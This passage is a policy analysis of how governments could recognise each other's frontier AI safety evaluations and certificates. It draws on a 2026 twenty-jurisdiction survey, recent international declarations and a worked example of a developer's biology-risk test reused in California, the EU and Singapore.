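A recognised certificate confirms that a specific version of a product met specific claims, but buyers, including governments, can still refuse to buy it. China's national accreditor belongs to the accreditation arrangement, but China has not joined the Common Criteria arrangement, which suggests that countries will trust a rival's laboratories with routine tests well before they trust its security certificates.

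### What twenty jurisdictions require

The precedents rely on common methods, supervised testers, or both. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, looked for such arrangements in places that regulate AI without hosting a frontier developer. Their sample includes the EU, Britain, Japan, India, Singapore and Kenya, and their data run to 30 July 2026.

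Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation or verification, spread over 16 of the 20 jurisdictions. Ninety provide for self-assessment and 30 allow for an independent third party, with some offering a choice and counting in both groups. Only six of the 136 are in binding law, and only four of those require an evaluation. In their section on evaluation, Schwab and colleagues count two binding duties on the companies that build models, one in the EU and one in South Korea. In their abstract, however, they write that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes such a duty, so Korea's position is unclear.

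These figures suggest that most governments have few independent certificates to exchange, since two countries that both let developers assess themselves have none to recognise. But the figures count provisions without measuring their importance, and the researchers chose the sample deliberately, so it doesn't represent the world.

Most of the provisions also name a kind of test without giving a benchmark, threshold or failure condition. This makes them weak as rules, but it may help with recognition, because governments that haven't yet written conflicting methods into law can still adopt a common one. Human uplift testing, which measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do, appears only twice in the sample, in the EU's Code of Practice and in the approach of Britain's AI Security Institute.

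Eleven of the jurisdictions have an evaluation body, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Schwab and colleagues treat this as the most important gap in the sample. It seriously hinders enforcement but is much less of an obstacle to sharing results. Governments accept studies from chemical laboratories that inspectors monitor, for example, even though those inspectors don't decide whether to ban a pesticide.

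### Singapore and Dubai

Singapore's 2024 Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI proposes a baseline set of required safety tests and, eventually, accreditation for those who run them. These would provide the common method and supervised testers that make up the OECD's system. Singapore has also published testing tools, including one that names specific technical attacks, and its government has committed to testing frontier models itself. None of this requires developers to do anything yet.

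Dubai has gone further with certification, but for a different purpose. The Dubai International Financial Centre is a free zone with its own commercial laws and data protection commissioner. The commissioner already had the power to accredit certification bodies, and a 2026 framework applies that power to AI systems. Schwab and colleagues call the framework the most explicit third-party certification structure in their sample. Certifiers examine, among other things, whether people retain control of a system.

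The framework builds on data protection rules, so a foreign authority would learn almost nothing from a certificate issued under it about whether B's model contains information on how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Elsewhere in the Emirates, the central bank's guidance calls for licensed firms to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. Under bills in Kenya and Nigeria, a regulator would accredit AI auditors, an idea that Schwab and colleagues trace to financial and standards regulation.

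Countries can get independent assessors quickly by borrowing from existing regulators, but the assessors' titles could cause confusion abroad. An "accredited AI auditor" might be an expert in privacy in one country and in bank security in another, and neither may be able to tell whether 16 biology answers were wrongly marked. A recognition agreement would have to match what the accreditations cover, not just their titles.

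### Two declarations without a duty to accept

On 21 September 2026, 22 political leaders issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. It asks companies for compulsory testing before deployment and for independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access. It also asks governments to coordinate common standards, and UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. According to Jefferson Public Radio, Finland's foreign ministry later said nearly 30 countries supported an international statement on independent evaluations, apparently this one.

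The statement doesn't oblige anyone to accept another country's results. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) adds that the statement creates no compulsory testing regime and that the United States, China, Britain and France were not listed among the signatories. The absence of the United States and China matters most, because each of the precedents relies on someone to supervise the laboratory where it operates, and most frontier developers operate in those two countries. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that an international framework will be very hard to create before the United States has a domestic one.

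California might fill part of the gap. Pasi Rajala, a Finnish deputy minister, thinks the state could play a key role by working with small nations. California can decide in its own law which foreign audits to accept, even though an American state can't sign a treaty.

Six countries and ten companies signed a further declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), on 9 November. France signed this time, as did OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that participants agreed to set up a common framework for evaluations, building on the work of the international network of government institutes, and to publish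 non-sensitive results in standard formats in a shared public repository.

The repository would make raw results easier to find and compare, but nobody would have to accept them. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more technical exchange on risk assessment but said that states could oversee models differently, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Her position fits the distinction between evidence and judgement. The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

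China is absent from both declarations, but the World Internet Conference's report, written mainly by Chinese institutions with a co-lead from Cambridge, calls for countries to coordinate model evaluations so that they produce evidence others can compare, interpret and review.

### B's biology test in three places

Suppose B is based in California and has written the 60% line into its own safety framework. It holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and an American accreditor has accredited its evaluation laboratory for this kind of test. B also wants to offer the model in the EU and Singapore. The last column assumes that Singapore has made its proposed tests compulsory.

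| What B has | California | EU | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved answers and logs | Reusable | Reusable | Reusable |
| The score of 54% | Reusable if the grading is sound | Redo if the test left refusals on | Reusable if the baseline test has the same procedure |
| Audit of its management system | Reusable after a gap analysis | Supporting evidence | Supporting evidence |
| Accreditation of its laboratory | Evidence of competence | Evidence of competence | Probably equivalent to a local accreditation |
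| Tests of safeguards | Reusable for the same version | Redo if the EU version differs | Redo in local languages |
| Decision to release | B applies its own framework | New argument to the AI Office | New decision |

In California, B may choose to get an audit under SB 813, which directs the state agency to minimize duplicated work. The auditor can use earlier reports, assessments or audits prepared to meet substantially similar requirements. According to Mondaq, these aren't automatically equivalent and require a gap analysis, which compares what the earlier audit covered with what the new one needs to cover. The auditor could reuse B's ISO/IEC 42001 audit findings on who approves a release and how staff report problems, but would have to check the answer key and grading script from scratch because that audit didn't examine them.

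The EU's AI Office could read the same logs. But if B's usual procedure counts refusals as wrong answers, the score would probably not meet the Code's requirement for state-of-the-art elicitation, and B would have to run the test again. B's California auditor might qualify on its merits as the outside evaluator the Code usually calls for, but neither SB 813 nor the Code makes a California designation count in Europe.

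Following the Code doesn't guarantee that B has met its legal duty either. B may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but as Schwab and colleagues explain, only a harmonised European standard would create a legal presumption of compliance, and none exists yet for general-purpose models. B must therefore persuade the AI Office that the remaining risk is acceptable, whatever 60% means under B's own framework.

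The accreditation would be more useful in Singapore. The American and Singaporean accreditors both take part in the global arrangement, so the Singaporean accreditor could treat B's laboratory much like a local one. The English-language knowledge score should also apply there, since the model's knowledge of biology is the same in every country. The model's safeguards may not work as well in Chinese, Malay and Tamil as in English, so B would have to test them separately in those languages.

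All of this reuse depends on B releasing the same version everywhere.

### Evaluators' time and copies of secrets

The main argument for recognition is that evaluators are scarce. Suppose a full biological evaluation takes four specialists 20 working days, or 80 person-days. Three jurisdictions that each run their own would use 240 person-days. If one runs the full evaluation and the other two each have four specialists spend five days on local checks, the total falls to 120. For 15 releases a year, recognition would reduce the need from roughly 16 full-time specialists to eight, and the other eight could study dangers that nobody is testing for.

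Repeating an evaluation in each jurisdiction also gives more organisations access to sensitive transcripts. If jurisdictions recognised each other's certificates, one evaluator could hold the transcripts and send the others the score, the methods and a signed statement.

But jurisdictions that rely on the same evaluation also share its mistakes. When the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one model on school mathematics, they found faults in their code because their scores disagreed. If two of them had accepted the third's score, they might never have noticed. If two teams each overlook a serious fault 30% of the time, and err independently, they would both overlook it only 9% of the time. Jurisdictions that recognise each other's results should therefore still repeat some of the evaluations, preferably chosen at random, and share the work.

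### Shopping for a lenient certifier

The main argument against recognition is that developers will go wherever certification is easiest. Suppose ten countries agree that a release certificate from any one of them counts in all ten, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a particular dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one would approve it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A developer could apply to one after another, or learn in advance which was most lenient. Certifiers that use similar methods will tend to make the same errors, which would lower that chance, but competition for developers' business could raise it.

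A medical device approved by one private certifier can be sold throughout the EU. In 2012, reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant with the same kind of flaws as one that had been recalled, and found certifiers willing to approve it. The EU has since introduced joint inspections of certifiers by officials from several countries and surprise visits to manufacturers.

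An AI agreement could copy those inspections. It could also require developers to disclose every earlier application and refusal, or allow only the authority where the developer is based to issue a certificate that counts abroad. The last rule would stop developers from shopping around for a certificate, but other countries would have to trust that authority not to favour an important local employer.

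The danger is smaller when countries recognise only results. A lenient laboratory can still report a score that is too low, but it can't decide what the score permits. A country with a 50% threshold would apply that threshold to B's 54% wherever B took the test. Governments can also use their combined markets to raise standards. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the UN, told Jefferson Public Radio that mid-sized countries working with California could pool their economic influence to get the largest companies to follow the joint statement's guidelines.

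### When a government can't explain its refusal

National security limits the recognition of foreign certificates more than leniency does. A government may test a model with questions based on classified knowledge of weapons, which it can't show to foreign evaluators, and it can't tell them which answers alarmed it. It may also distrust a foreign developer no matter what the developer's home government certifies. Schwab and colleagues left defence and national security rules out of their survey, partly because governments often don't publish them, so the survey's figures can't show how common such conflicts would be.

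Members of the Common Criteria arrangement can decline a certificate if accepting it would break their own law, and they can set extra requirements for systems that handle national secrets. An AI agreement would almost certainly need a similar exception. A broad exception would let governments cite security to protect local companies, but the most capable countries might not join if it were too narrow. Members could require a government that refuses a certificate to explain its decision privately to security-cleared officials from other members, although that would work only among close allies.

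Countries that don't trust each other could still exchange evidence they can check for themselves, such as B's saved answers. If B also provides access to the exact version it tested, a foreign authority can repeat part of the test and add its own classified questions.
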